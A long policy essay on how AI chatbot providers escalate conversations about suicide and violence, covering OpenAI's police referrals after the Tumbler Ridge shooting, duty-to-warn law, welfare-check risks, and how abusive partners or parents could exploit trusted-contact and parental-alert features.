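British Columbia alleges that a warning to police could have prevented the shooting. As 정 points out, it is still unproven how specific the conversations were and whether a report would have stopped the attack. OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), so outsiders can't judge what officers would have learned from it.

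Eight months passed between the ban and the attack. A report in June might have led to a visit, a mental health assessment or a search for guns. The RCMP said after the shooting that officers had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there but later returned them to their lawful owner. This history might have led officers to take a warning from OpenAI more seriously, but the earlier visits had not removed the danger. The Decoder reported other warning signs online, including on the gaming platform Roblox.

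Suppose there was a 50% chance that police would have acted on the report, a 50% chance that they would then have found grounds to remove guns or arrange treatment, and a 40% chance that this would still have protected people eight months later. The report would then have had a 10% chance of preventing the attack. These numbers are guesses, but even a 10% chance of saving eight people would easily have justified a police visit.

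Any rule OpenAI makes has to apply to all similar accounts, though. If one in 1,000 of them belonged to someone who would go on to kill, and referring that person had a 10% chance of preventing the attack, OpenAI would have to make an average of 10,000 referrals to prevent one attack. If the figure were one in 20, it would need 200. To choose a sensible threshold, OpenAI needs to know how many of the people it banned but did not report went on to hurt someone, and police could help it find out.

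I think the employees who wanted to call the police were right in this case. Several people who had read the conversations were worried about real violence, and OpenAI was already certain enough to close the account. A referral would have let police combine the conversations with what they knew about the household, which OpenAI could not do.

### OpenAI's referrals since the shooting

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or over two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It said publicly that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. Readers therefore can't tell what effect the looser criteria had, or how many referrals were false alarms.

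In one of the two cases OpenAI cited, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo had allegedly spoken in conversations over two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

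If the allegations are true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that experts also stressed the need to examine the whole conversation. They are right, because a shocking sentence may answer a question from the chatbot or be part of a story the user was writing with it. A provider should send police both sides of the relevant exchange.

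The law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued after the shooting that companies should have to publish their escalation standards and how many disclosures they make to the authorities each year. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to particular figures. The most useful figures would be the share of referrals in which police found a credible threat and the number in which anyone, including the user, was hurt during the police response.

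### Facebook's calls to emergency responders

Facebook has contacted emergency services about suicidal users since at least 2017. That November it announced software that scanned posts and live videos for signs of suicide risk, including worried comments from friends such as "Are you ok?" Trained reviewers then decided whether to offer the user resources or contact local responders. Facebook said this detection had led to more than 100 welfare checks in the previous month. It did not use the software in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter.

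A year later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in twelve months. Meta has since reported more than 19,000 suicide-related referrals in a year, or about 52 a day. The figures may not count the same thing, because Meta can refer someone whom responders never reach. The increase could also reflect better detection, a lower threshold for referral or more users in distress.

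Meta has published almost nothing about what happened to these people. Its totals don't show how many were in danger, were found by responders, went to hospital or were alive a month later. Natasha Singer of The New York Times obtained a few of the police reports in 2018. In one Ohio case, a woman told the officer she wasn't suicidal, but he took her to hospital for an evaluation anyway. A few reports can't show whether such cases are common, but Meta could commission a study with several police forces or ambulance services and publish the results.

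In July 2026, Meta announced a plan to contact emergency services about Meta AI users, which would extend this practice to private conversations with a chatbot. It does not appear to have announced the plan's launch. Meta has made tens of thousands of these calls and ought to publish what it has learned from them before it expands the programme.

### The clinician's duty to protect

People who think OpenAI should have warned the police often compare the company to a therapist. The comparison comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

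In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The therapist in this case had contacted the police, but that did not prevent the victim's death.

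State laws have since diverged. California now protects a therapist from liability unless the patient made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If so, the therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Many states impose a similar duty, while others, such as Texas, allow a therapist to disclose a threat but don't require it. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend the duty to warn to patients who were a danger only to themselves.

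The duty in *Tarasoff* is based on the relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist agrees to treat a particular person, examines them and can ask follow-up questions or arrange hospital care. OpenAI provides software to hundreds of millions of people it has never met, and its reviewers see only text. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has yet applied the duty at the centre of British Columbia's claim to an AI company.

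The plaintiffs still have a serious argument. OpenAI chose to monitor for violence, had staff review this account and decided that the user was too dangerous to keep as a customer. 정 points out that a company that looks for danger may then face more liability than one that never looks. A court could reduce this problem by asking whether the company followed a reasonable process after finding danger, and by penalising companies that deliberately avoid looking.

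A strict duty could also backfire. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they introduced mandatory duties to warn, and estimated that the laws increased homicides by 5%. He suggested that patients may avoid treatment or hide violent thoughts, and that therapists may avoid dangerous patients. This is one study, and states that adopted such laws may have differed in other ways. But a strict duty could similarly drive chatbot users away.

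### What the law allows a provider to disclose

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars providers of email and similar services from disclosing the contents of users' messages. But in an emergency, a provider may give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. "Any person" includes the user, so the exception covers suicide as well as violence.

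The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it. It also covers disclosure only to government bodies, so a provider can't rely on it to send a user's messages to a friend or to the target of a threat. Trusted Contact doesn't need the exception because the user consents in advance. To warn a threatened stranger, a provider would usually have to go through the police, whereas a therapist can warn the person directly. Congress wrote the Act in 1986, and courts have not settled how far it applies to conversations with a chatbot, but OpenAI's own policy uses much the same test for emergencies.

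American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. A similar duty to report threats would be harder to apply, because staff can usually recognise an illegal image on sight but would have to judge what a user means to identify a threat. Companies afraid of penalties would probably report many ambiguous conversations, and police could then miss the serious ones.

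Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, also permits disclosure in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. This exception is broader than the American one because the business can disclose the information to anyone who needs it, including a relative. The business must then tell the user about the disclosure in writing without delay. The Act did not require OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar in June 2025, but it probably would have allowed a report if staff had judged the danger to be an emergency.

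The Logic reported that after the shooting, Canada's federal government threatened to legislate unless OpenAI made changes, and reconvened an expert panel on online harms. A threat or a bill creates no duty to report. Even after Parliament passes an act, some provisions may not apply until the government brings them into force. A provider should therefore check when any new reporting rule takes effect before telling reviewers that Canadian law requires them to call the police.

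### When a welfare check goes wrong

Most welfare checks probably end without injury, but nobody counts all the checks in the United States, so the risk per visit is unknown. The Washington Post found 178 cases between 2019 and 2021 in which police shot and killed people they had been called to help. About one in five people in the Post's full database of fatal police shootings had a known mental illness.

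Julie Ward and colleagues reported in 2024 that American police shot about 1,769 people a year between 2015 and 2020, 55% of them fatally. Shootings during welfare checks and those involving people with mental health needs were among the most likely to be fatal. This finding is about how likely people are to die once they are shot, and it doesn't show that welfare checks are more likely than other calls to end in a shooting.

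A person who asks police to check on someone may not expect the visit to turn violent. In October 2019, a neighbour in Fort Worth, Texas, called a non-emergency line because Atatiana Jefferson's front door was open late at night. An officer who came to look shot her through a window of her home. The neighbour lived across the street and knew the family, while someone reviewing a chatbot conversation knows much less about the home and who is inside.

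A police visit can do harm even when no one is physically injured. Officers may handcuff someone who has committed no crime, in front of their children or neighbours, and the person may conclude that it is dangerous to tell anyone about suicidal thoughts. If the visit followed a chatbot conversation they believed was private, they may also stop using the chatbot.

An inaccurate or outdated address can send officers to someone with no connection to the conversation. In December 2017, a man in Los Angeles falsely told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. He was trying to frighten an online gamer, who had given out an old address. Police went there and killed Andrew Finch, who was not involved. Making a false report to send armed police to someone's home is known as swatting.

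Swatters can use a chatbot to pose as another person and type violent threats so that police raid that person's home. Futurism asked how OpenAI would prevent this with ChatGPT. A provider can check whether the name in the conversation matches the account's payment details, and whether the user normally logs in from the same area. A reviewer should be suspicious if the user of a new account volunteers a full name and address along with a threat. If the threat seems serious enough to report, the provider should tell police that the user's identity is unconfirmed.

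### Mobile crisis teams

Some places can send a mobile crisis team instead of police. The team is usually a mental health worker and a medic or peer supporter, who together can calm the person, assess the danger and arrange further care. Denver's STAR programme sends a clinician and a paramedic to some 911 calls. In its first six months it responded to 748 calls, and none led to an arrest. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne estimated in 2022 that the programme reduced reports of the minor crimes it targeted by 34%, with no clear effect on violent crime.

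An older programme in Eugene, Oregon, called CAHOOTS, reported that it asked for police backup about 150 times in roughly 24,000 calls in 2019, or 0.6%. Many of the 24,000 calls were for transport, minor medical problems and similar needs, so the figure makes crisis work look safer than it is. It still suggests that unarmed teams can handle a large number of calls without police backup. CAHOOTS stopped serving Eugene in April 2025 because of funding problems, which are another weakness of these teams.

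Many areas have no mobile crisis team, or none at night. Teams may take an hour to arrive and often won't enter a home where someone has a weapon. They suit a user who has a suicide plan but can safely wait that long. Someone who has already begun an attempt needs an ambulance. Providers could ask ThroughLine or the 988 network for a current list of local teams, because a reviewer has no time to search for one during a crisis.

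### A decision procedure for reviewers

The procedure below assumes that software has flagged a conversation and a trained reviewer has opened it. It would require OpenAI to contact emergency services about some suicidal adults, which its published rules don't currently provide for.

1. **Identify who is in danger.** Decide whether the user may hurt themselves, someone else or both. If both, follow the steps for each.
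2. **Check for an emergency.** If the user has begun a suicide attempt or seems about to attack someone, go straight to step 6. A second reviewer should read the conversation while the first makes the call.
3. **Read the context.** Look at both sides of the conversation and any relevant history. Consider whether it could be fiction, a quotation or an attempt to get someone else into trouble. If the meaning is unclear, have the chatbot ask the user directly.
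4. **For suicide risk that can wait, use the least forceful help likely to work.** Offer a counsellor, and alert the trusted contact or linked parent if there is one. If nobody can help and the danger remains serious, request a mobile crisis team. A contact's failure to reply is not enough reason to send police.
5. **For possible violence, consult a specialist the same day.** Don't close the case only because the user hasn't named a target or a date. Refer it to police if the threat is credible and waiting could put someone at risk. If the specialist decides against a referral, record why and set a date to look again.
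6. **Find the location.** Ask the user, then check any address they have saved for emergencies, then ask their contact. Never present a location inferred from an internet connection as a home address. Give it to the dispatcher as a clue and explain how far off it may be.
7. **Call the service nearest the user.** Ask for an ambulance if the user is hurt, and for officers with mental health training if police must attend. Tell the dispatcher what the user wrote and when, whether there may be weapons or children in the home, and what remains uncertain. Send the relevant messages with the chatbot's replies.
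8. **Tell the user that help is coming.** Explain who will arrive and why. Delay this only if there is a specific reason to think that the warning would put the user, a possible victim or the responders in danger.
9. **Find out what happened.** Ask the dispatcher to confirm that responders reached the right person. A supervisor should review every call within 72 hours and record any injury, wrong address or false alarm.
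10. **Reopen old cases when something changes.** Look again at a case that ended without a referral if the user opens another account, new information arrives or the company loosens its criteria.

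## When the contact or guardian is the danger

Trusted Contact and parental alerts both rely on the recipient wanting the user to be safe. Most recipients do, but some people are suicidal partly because of what a partner or parent does to them. An alert gives that partner or parent new information and a respectable reason to step in. *AI's Next Safety Test*, from the Australian think tank Per Capita, criticises AI companies for focusing on users' psychological distress while doing little for people endangered by those around them.

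Often the danger is coercive control, a pattern of monitoring, threats and restriction by which one person dominates another. Victims and outsiders can both find it hard to recognise, because the controller rarely calls it control. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to abused women, notes that a partner who wants a woman's location tends to cite love, worry or protection. A partner's request to be her trusted contact sounds just as caring.

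### A partner who demands to be named

Suppose a man tells his girlfriend to name him as her trusted contact. He can stand beside her while she fills in the form, and the invitation he receives proves that she named him. Later he can pick up her phone and look in the settings, or ask ChatGPT, which can report the status of a user's trusted contact. Because each account allows only one contact, naming him also prevents her from naming her sister or best friend.

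If a woman's trusted contact is her abusive partner, he learns from an OpenAI alert that she has discussed suicide and that she confides in a chatbot. OpenAI doesn't send him the conversation, but if he has her password he may be able to read it anyway, including what she wrote about him and any plan to leave. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 89 abuse survivors and professionals who help them, 28 of whom described victims who had shared their passwords to show trust while the relationship was still good. He can also use the alert against her, by telling her family that she is unstable or arguing in court that she can't look after their children.

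The user can also be the abuser. *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that 14.0% of American women and 7.7% of men had had a partner who threatened suicide or self-harm because the partner was upset with them. A man who makes such threats could name the woman who is trying to leave him as his trusted contact. If he then typed the threat into ChatGPT, OpenAI might ask her to get in touch with him, and the request would carry more weight because trained staff had approved it.

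She can decline his invitation, but if she accepted it while they were together, her removal may take up to a week. The man may really be suicidal, so OpenAI shouldn't ignore what he writes. But it should let her leave the role immediately, and it should find him help from someone else.

### A violent parent

A violent father who receives an alert about his daughter learns what kind of concern OpenAI has, though not what she wrote. He may take her phone, make her open the conversation and punish her for talking about the family. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which half of parents said they knew the password to their teenager's email account. The father also hears about the crisis before any doctor or teacher does, which gives him time to prepare an explanation for her injuries.

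The link gives him some control even if he never receives an alert. He can set quiet hours for every evening, when he is at home and she is most likely to want help. If she unlinks the accounts, OpenAI notifies him, so she may reasonably decide that it is safer to stay linked and stop confiding in ChatGPT.

### A teenager who is not out at home

An alert about suicide doesn't mention sexuality or gender identity, but a worried parent will ask what is wrong. A boy whose classmates bully him for being gay then has to lie or come out in the middle of a crisis. If his parents search his phone, they may find out that he is gay before he has decided what to tell them. Meta's summaries of the topics a teenager has discussed could give them another clue.

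Many parents would respond with love. Others might cut their suicidal teenager off from his friends, send him to someone who promises to change his sexuality, or throw him out and leave him homeless.

People other than parents can use the secret too. *Navigating technology-facilitated abuse* studied young adults in Kenya who were living with HIV or belonged to groups at higher risk of it. Most of the financial abuse it documented involved exposing a person's sexuality or gender identity, or threatening to. A trusted contact who reads the conversation after an alert could make the same threat against an adult who isn't out.

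### A carer who exploits an older or disabled adult

OpenAI suggests a friend, relative or caregiver as a trusted contact. For many older or disabled people, choosing a caregiver makes sense because the caregiver is nearby and knows their health. But Levy and Schneier cite an estimate that roughly 10% of older adults suffer abuse, neglect or financial exploitation, and note that relatives commit most elder abuse.

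A carer who is taking an older woman's money might set up her account, tick the consent box and name himself as the trusted contact. An alert would tell him that she is in distress and has been talking about it. He could take away the tablet, or tell her doctor that she is confused and that he should manage her affairs. If she reported the theft later, he could point to the alert as evidence that nobody should rely on what she says.

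Levy and Schneier describe a similar problem with cameras in nursing homes. When a resident can't consent, the law usually lets a representative do so, often the same relative who wants the camera. Trusted Contact has no formal role for a representative, but a carer who operates someone's device can give consent in practice. A disabled user who needs the carer's help to type may never be able to object in private.

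### Separated parents in dispute

A teenager can link to only one parent, so separated parents may compete for the link. Each could press the child to unlink the other, and the parent without the link would hear nothing in a crisis. If the father has the link, only he or the teenager can remove it, so the mother can't do so herself even if a court has ordered him to stay away.

The linked parent can use an alert in the dispute. He may tell the court that the child became suicidal in the mother's care, although the alert doesn't identify the cause. He may also turn up at her home or ask the police to go there, and say that OpenAI told him to check on his child.

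Abusers already use children's devices in this way. Freed and colleagues heard of at least ten cases in which an abuser gave a device to a child he shared with the survivor. A social worker explained that during custody disputes, abusers use the phone to find out what is going on in the other home. A ChatGPT link reveals much less than a phone, since it doesn't show the child's location or conversations. But the mother may find it just as hard to object to, because refusing a safety feature makes her look careless.

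### How common partner abuse through technology is

Freed and colleagues held focus groups with 39 survivors, all women, and interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers, at five support centres in New York City. Most of the attacks they heard about needed no technical skill. The abuser had bought the phone, paid for the family plan, known the password or guessed the answer to a security question. In 47 accounts, abusers had tracked victims through location services, including apps made for finding lost phones or keeping children safe. The researchers use the term "UI-bound adversary" for someone who does harm through an account's ordinary screens and buttons. A coerced trusted contact would fit this description.

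The study is good evidence of how abusers work, but it can't show how many people they affect, because every survivor in it had already sought help. Zhang Kudon and colleagues got a better idea of that number by surveying 15,609 American adults in 2023 and 2024. The table shows the share of respondents who had ever had a partner do each of these things, with or without technology.

| A partner had ever | Women | Men |
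|---|---|---|
| Monitored them by insisting on knowing their whereabouts and activities | 18.6% | 13.9% |
| Tried to keep them from family or friends | 16.0% | 10.6% |
| Made decisions that should have been theirs | 15.2% | 10.3% |

Far fewer were in such a relationship at the time. In the previous 12 months, 3.4% of women and 2.5% of men had experienced psychological aggression from a partner, which includes these behaviours as well as insults and humiliation. Only 16.5% of the people the researchers approached took part, so all these figures are uncertain.

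Estimates of abuse through technology vary so widely that a single figure means little. Storey and Pina (2025), in *Technology-facilitated intimate partner violence*, found published rates from 1.8% to 84%, depending on what researchers counted and whom they asked. NORC, an American research organisation, found that seven in ten young adults had experienced technology-facilitated abuse, but this figure is not limited to abuse by partners. In *Technology-facilitated abuse as a risk factor for STI and pregnancy*, a study of Latine adolescents in California, 41.7% reported such abuse in at least one of four survey rounds. The most common form was a partner repeatedly contacting them to ask where they were or who they were with, and a controlling partner might use the role of trusted contact in the same way.

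Some people don't regard monitoring by a partner as abuse. In the Australian eSafety Commissioner's *Track, harass, repeat*, 9.7% of respondents thought it reasonable to expect both a partner's passcodes and the ability to track them at any time. Someone who believes that may name a controlling partner as their trusted contact without being threatened.

In a large survey of adults in England, Sally McManus and colleagues reported in 2022 that about half of those who had attempted suicide in the past year had experienced violence or abuse from a partner at some point, and almost a quarter had experienced it within that year. Partner abuse is much more common among suicidal people than among everyone else, so a provider that relied on the general rate when designing alerts would badly underestimate the problem.

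### Violent parents and outed students

American child-protection agencies identified about 600,000 victims of abuse or neglect in 2021, and about 77% of the perpetrators were a parent of the child. That share is high partly because these agencies mainly investigate people who care for children. Most of the cases were neglect. The 77% figure also doesn't measure how many parents are violent, because most perpetrators could be parents even if nearly all parents were safe.

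In a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention survey of high-school students in the first half of 2021, 11% said a parent or another adult at home had physically abused them during the pandemic, and 55% reported emotional abuse, which included insults and swearing. If the 11% rate also applied to teenagers in crisis with linked accounts, 110 of every 1,000 correct alerts would go to a home with recent violence, though not always to the violent adult.

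The true number for chatbots could be higher, because abused children are more likely to become suicidal and controlling parents may insist on a link. It could also be lower, because abused teenagers may refuse the link or hide their account. No provider has published how often users say that the contact or parent is dangerous, or how often an alert led to violence.

Safety software that schools use to monitor students can reveal a student's sexuality. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring software had outed them or someone they knew. The share who were outed themselves could be lower, because several students may know about the same case. In 2025, the Associated Press and The Seattle Times examined records from schools in Vancouver, Washington, and found at least six students whom the software had potentially outed to school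 staff.

Unlike schools, parents who get an alert from ChatGPT don't see the flagged text, so a chatbot alert should out fewer teenagers directly. But teenagers may tell a chatbot things they would never write in a school document, and a parent who searches the phone after an alert could learn more.

### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, the British helpline charity Samaritans launched a free service called Radar. A subscriber connected a Twitter account, and Radar scanned the tweets of everyone that account followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "tired of being alone". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to offer support.

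The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this, and Radar didn't notify them. By the charity's count, Radar covered more than 1.6 million accounts within days, with only about 3,000 subscribers. Many Twitter users who talked openly about their mental health were horrified. They pointed out that a stalker or an abusive former partner could follow someone's public account and get an email when that person was most vulnerable.

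Samaritans replied that the tweets were public and that subscribers could already see them. That was true, but without Radar a stalker had to keep watching and might miss a tweet that Radar would have flagged. Individuals couldn't opt out at first. Later they could do so by messaging the charity, but that didn't help anyone who hadn't heard of Radar. Samaritans suspended the service on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and closed it permanently the following March.

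Trusted Contact avoids Radar's main mistake, because users choose the recipient and know that an alert is possible. Staff also check each case, whereas Radar relied on matching phrases. But a woman whose partner forced her to name him is in much the same position as the people Radar monitored, because someone she didn't freely choose will be alerted when she is at her lowest.

### What OpenAI's rules provide

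OpenAI's published rules contain few protections against a dangerous contact or parent.

| Safeguard | Trusted Contact | Linked parent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving without the other person's knowledge | No; OpenAI notifies the removed contact | No; OpenAI notifies the parent |
| Choosing someone else | Yes, one person at a time | Only another parent or guardian |
| Checking for abuse before an alert | No published rule | No published rule |
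| Sending the case to an abuse or child-protection service instead | No published rule | No published rule |
| Limiting detail | Mentions suicide; no transcript | Gives the type of concern; no transcript |
| Asking regularly whether the choice is still safe | No published rule | No published rule |

OpenAI may give reviewers private instructions, perhaps so that abusers can't learn how to get around them. But a frightened user needs to know before confiding whether staff will listen if she says her contact is dangerous. Meta also doesn't appear to have published a rule for Meta AI alerts when a teenager says the supervising parent is violent. Gemini doesn't send parents crisis alerts, so this danger doesn't arise there.

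### Leaving without telling the controller

Levy and Schneier warn that cutting off an intruder's access, the usual advice after a security breach, can be dangerous in an abusive relationship. The abuser may take the loss of access as proof that the victim is hiding something and become more violent. Diana Freed told KUOW that she doesn't advise survivors to remove a monitoring app immediately. Levy and Schneier criticise Apple for notifying people when someone stops sharing their location with them, and OpenAI's notice to a removed contact has the same fault.

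OpenAI is more tactful when the contact leaves, telling the user only that the person is unable to take the role at this time and that there may be various reasons. When the user removes a contact, OpenAI could send that contact an equally vague message, or preferably none. A good friend might then wrongly believe they would still hear about a crisis. That seems acceptable, because the user can tell a friend about the removal but may not be able to manage a violent partner who learns of it.

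A silent removal doesn't help if the partner checks the settings. OpenAI could offer a hidden pause, which would leave his name on the screen but stop the alerts. This would mislead honest contacts too, and a user who forgot about the pause would have no protection. It would be better to offer it only to users who say they are afraid of their contact, along with a domestic abuse helpline number.

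It is harder to justify dropping notices to parents about unlinking, because a teenager may also unlink before a suicide attempt. Neutral wording, such as "Your accounts are no longer linked", would avoid blaming the teenager, but a parent who didn't end the link will guess that the teenager did. Delaying the notice would give the teenager time to reach a safe adult. A sensible compromise is to notify parents promptly by default and let a reviewer hold the notice if the teenager has described danger at home.

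### Another adult for a teenager

Letting teenagers name an aunt, a grandparent or a school counsellor as a contact would help those with a dangerous parent and those whose parents are hard to reach. This adult may not be able to consent to treatment, but they can stay with the teenager and call for help.

The main risk is that an adult who wants to exploit a child could ask to be the child's trusted contact. A man grooming a 14-year-old online would find it useful to know when she was desperate and had not told her parents. The provider would have to verify the adult's identity and ask how the two know each other. It could favour people whose role it can check, such as staff at the teenager's school. These checks take time, so a teenager would need to name the adult well before a crisis.

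Parents may also object if a company tells a relative about their child without telling them. This objection is strong when the parents pose no danger to the teenager, and the provider could address it by also alerting a parent unless the teenager has given a reason not to.

### Checking for abuse before an alert

Before sending any alert, a reviewer should look for signs that the recipient has hurt, threatened or exploited the user. Brokerage rules already make an exception for contacts suspected of exploiting the customer. American health privacy rules let a clinician refuse to recognize someone as a patient's representative if the clinician reasonably believes that the person has abused or could endanger the patient.

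The reviewer will often find no sign of abuse, because many victims don't mention it or don't think of it as abuse. When ChatGPT warns the user that an alert is possible, it could therefore ask, "Would contacting Alex put you in any danger?" An adult could answer yes just to stop the alert, but adults should be free to stop it anyway.

Asking the question can itself put the user at risk because, as Levy and Schneier point out, abusers often share a home with their victims and can read their screens. The user should be able to answer with one tap, and the question should then disappear from the conversation. Searching older conversations for signs of abuse would catch more cases, but it would delay the alert and require staff to read more private material. If the user seems likely to act within minutes, the reviewer should ask the question and skip the search.

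### Child protection and specialist counsellors

If the usual recipient is unsafe, the user still needs help. A domestic abuse helpline can help an adult plan how to leave, and a child abuse helpline can explain to a teenager what will happen after a report. Many survivors will not seek this help on their own. NORC found that fewer than 30% of young adults who had experienced technology-facilitated abuse had sought professional help, and that people abused by a partner were less likely to go to the police.

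Child-protection agencies have powers that a helpline lacks, such as seeking a child's removal from a violent home. But they usually need a name and address, and they may take a day or more to respond unless the danger is immediate. They also tend to interview the accused parent, who may work out who spoke to whom. Hyunil Kim and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 37% of American children, and 53% of Black children, experience an investigation by age 18. A provider that reported every angry remark about a parent would put many more families through investigations for no benefit.

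The threshold for making a report therefore needs to be higher than the threshold for offering counselling. A teenager who writes that her father is "so abusive" for taking her phone may need a follow-up question, but if she describes a beating, someone trained in child protection needs to read the conversation the same day.

### Less detail and regular checks

Leaving the conversation out of the alert protects users whose contact can't open their account. It does little for someone whose partner knows the password, because the alert may prompt the partner to log in and look for it. Including the time of the conversation adds little to this risk, since the partner could scroll through a week of chats in a few minutes. If the reviewer suspects abuse, they should send the alert to someone else, because even a shorter message would reveal the crisis to the abuser.

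A trusted contact who was safe when the user chose them may be dangerous a few months later. Levy and Schneier recommend periodically asking users whether their sharing settings still suit them, and note that Facebook offers to change privacy settings when someone marks a relationship as over. Users often tell ChatGPT about a break-up before they tell anyone else, and it could then ask whether they want to keep their trusted contact.

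Some users would find the question intrusive, and a partner who reads the conversation would see it. An email reminder is worse, because it can appear on a shared tablet. The provider could let users choose where reminders should appear when they enrol. None of this helps a woman whose partner is watching when she answers, and software usually can't detect that he is there.

### A 14-year-old with a violent father

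Suppose Maya, who is 14, tells ChatGPT at 10 p.m. that she wants to die. She says her father, whose account is linked to hers, beat her last week and will do it again if he finds out she has told anyone. He is downstairs. Her mother is dead, and an aunt lives 20 minutes away.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested a similar case. One of its fictional teenagers, a 14-year-old whose mother had died, said she would be in grave danger if ChatGPT contacted her abusive father. No alert arrived, but none arrived for the teenagers with other problems either, so the test doesn't show that OpenAI deliberately protected her.

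Under OpenAI's published rules, reviewers who found a serious concern could alert Maya's father, get help for her from other people, or alert no one.

| | If Maya's father is violent | If the accusation is false |
|---|---|---|
| Alert her father | He might stop an attempt, but he might also beat her or take her phone | She gets help from someone in the house |
| Alert no one | He learns nothing, but she remains suicidal and in a violent home | She faces the crisis alone |
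| Bring in a counsellor, her aunt and child protection | She gets help with both dangers | Help takes longer, and her father may face an investigation |

The best argument for alerting her father is that he could be in her room within a minute, and nobody else could. But an alert helps only if the recipient comforts her and keeps her safe, and by her account he would do the opposite. Alerting no one avoids provoking him, but if she stops replying, nobody will know she is in danger.

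The third option is better, and it could work like this:

1. ChatGPT asks whether she has hurt herself or is about to, and whether her father can see the screen. A reviewer puts a hold on any alert to him.
2. If she is in immediate danger, the reviewer gets her address and calls emergency services. The dispatcher needs to know about the alleged beating, so that responders speak to her away from her father and don't simply hand her back to him.
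3. If she can safely wait, ChatGPT offers to connect her to a crisis counsellor. It explains that the counsellor may have to report the beating.
4. ChatGPT asks whether there is an adult she trusts. If she agrees, the reviewer calls her aunt and warns her not to ring the father.
5. A child-protection specialist reads the conversation that night and, if the account seems credible, makes a report. The report includes the suicide risk and states that her father has not been told.
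6. OpenAI stops alerts to her father but leaves the link visible until the agency or her aunt has a plan to keep her safe. If it ended the link that night, the notice could tell him that something had happened.

Maya might have invented the beating to keep her father from hearing about her suicidal thoughts. If so, she loses some time under this procedure, and an innocent man may go through a distressing investigation, but she would still have a counsellor and an aunt looking after her. Lying would also be a poor way to keep her secret, since it would bring more adults into her life. If she is telling the truth, sending the alert to her father could get her badly hurt.

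The plan also depends on OpenAI having Maya's address and her aunt's name, but she might refuse to give them, and her account may not contain either. In that case ChatGPT should keep talking with her, repeat the offer of a counsellor and ask again about somewhere safe she could go. Even if her father's phone number is the only one on file, that doesn't make him safe to call.

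## Whether telling someone reduces harm

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a trial or cohort study testing whether chatbot alerts prevent suicide attempts or deaths, and the companies that send the alerts had not released outcome data. The alerts could be saving lives, making no difference or doing harm overall. Most of the useful evidence comes from programmes that involve friends, relatives or clinicians in other ways.

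### What companies and researchers have measured

OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption", but this concerns only enrolment. The company's first report on teenagers came closer to measuring an effect. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, which OpenAI cites as a sign that the reminders work. But many chats end within any given five minutes, so the figure means little without a comparison to similar chats with no reminder. News coverage of the report mentioned neither the number of parental alerts nor what happened after them.

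Outside researchers have mostly studied earlier steps. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* used simulated users to test whether chatbots recognise danger, and Common Sense Media tested whether alerts arrive. Neither involved a real person in danger, so neither could show whether an alert helps. Ajmani and colleagues asked real people what they had done after turning to a chatbot in a crisis. They counted it as a modest success if someone calmed down and didn't carry out a plan to hurt themselves, even if they sought no other help. However, the answers relied on memory, and the study wasn't about alerts.

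The table ranks the indirect evidence by how closely each programme resembles a chatbot alert, starting with the closest.

| Programme | What it shares with a chatbot alert | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| School monitoring | Software flags a young person's writing and an adult hears about it | School staff can usually read the flagged text |
| Youth-Nominated Support Team | The young person names adults who will help | Staff train the adults and support them for months |
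| Safety planning with follow-up calls | The patient lists people to contact | Clinicians phone the patient repeatedly |
| Family-based treatment | Parents become involved after self-harm | A therapist works with the family |
| Caring contacts | Someone sends a short message after a crisis | The messages go to the patient and continue for a year or more |

### School monitoring

The best evidence comes from school monitoring software, which has been in use long enough to be studied, but even that evidence is very limited. In 2023, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, found only scant evidence of the software's benefits or risks. Gaggle, a company that sells it, has advertised the number of students whose lives it believes it saved, but it can't know how many of them would have survived without an alert.

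Individual cases give mixed evidence. The alert in Neosho very probably helped the girl police found, but nobody appears to have published what happened to students after the 72 involuntary hospitalisations in Polk County. School districts adopted the software at different times, so researchers could compare hospital visits for self-harm between early and late adopters. This would cost less than a new trial and provide the most relevant evidence yet.

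### The Youth-Nominated Support Team

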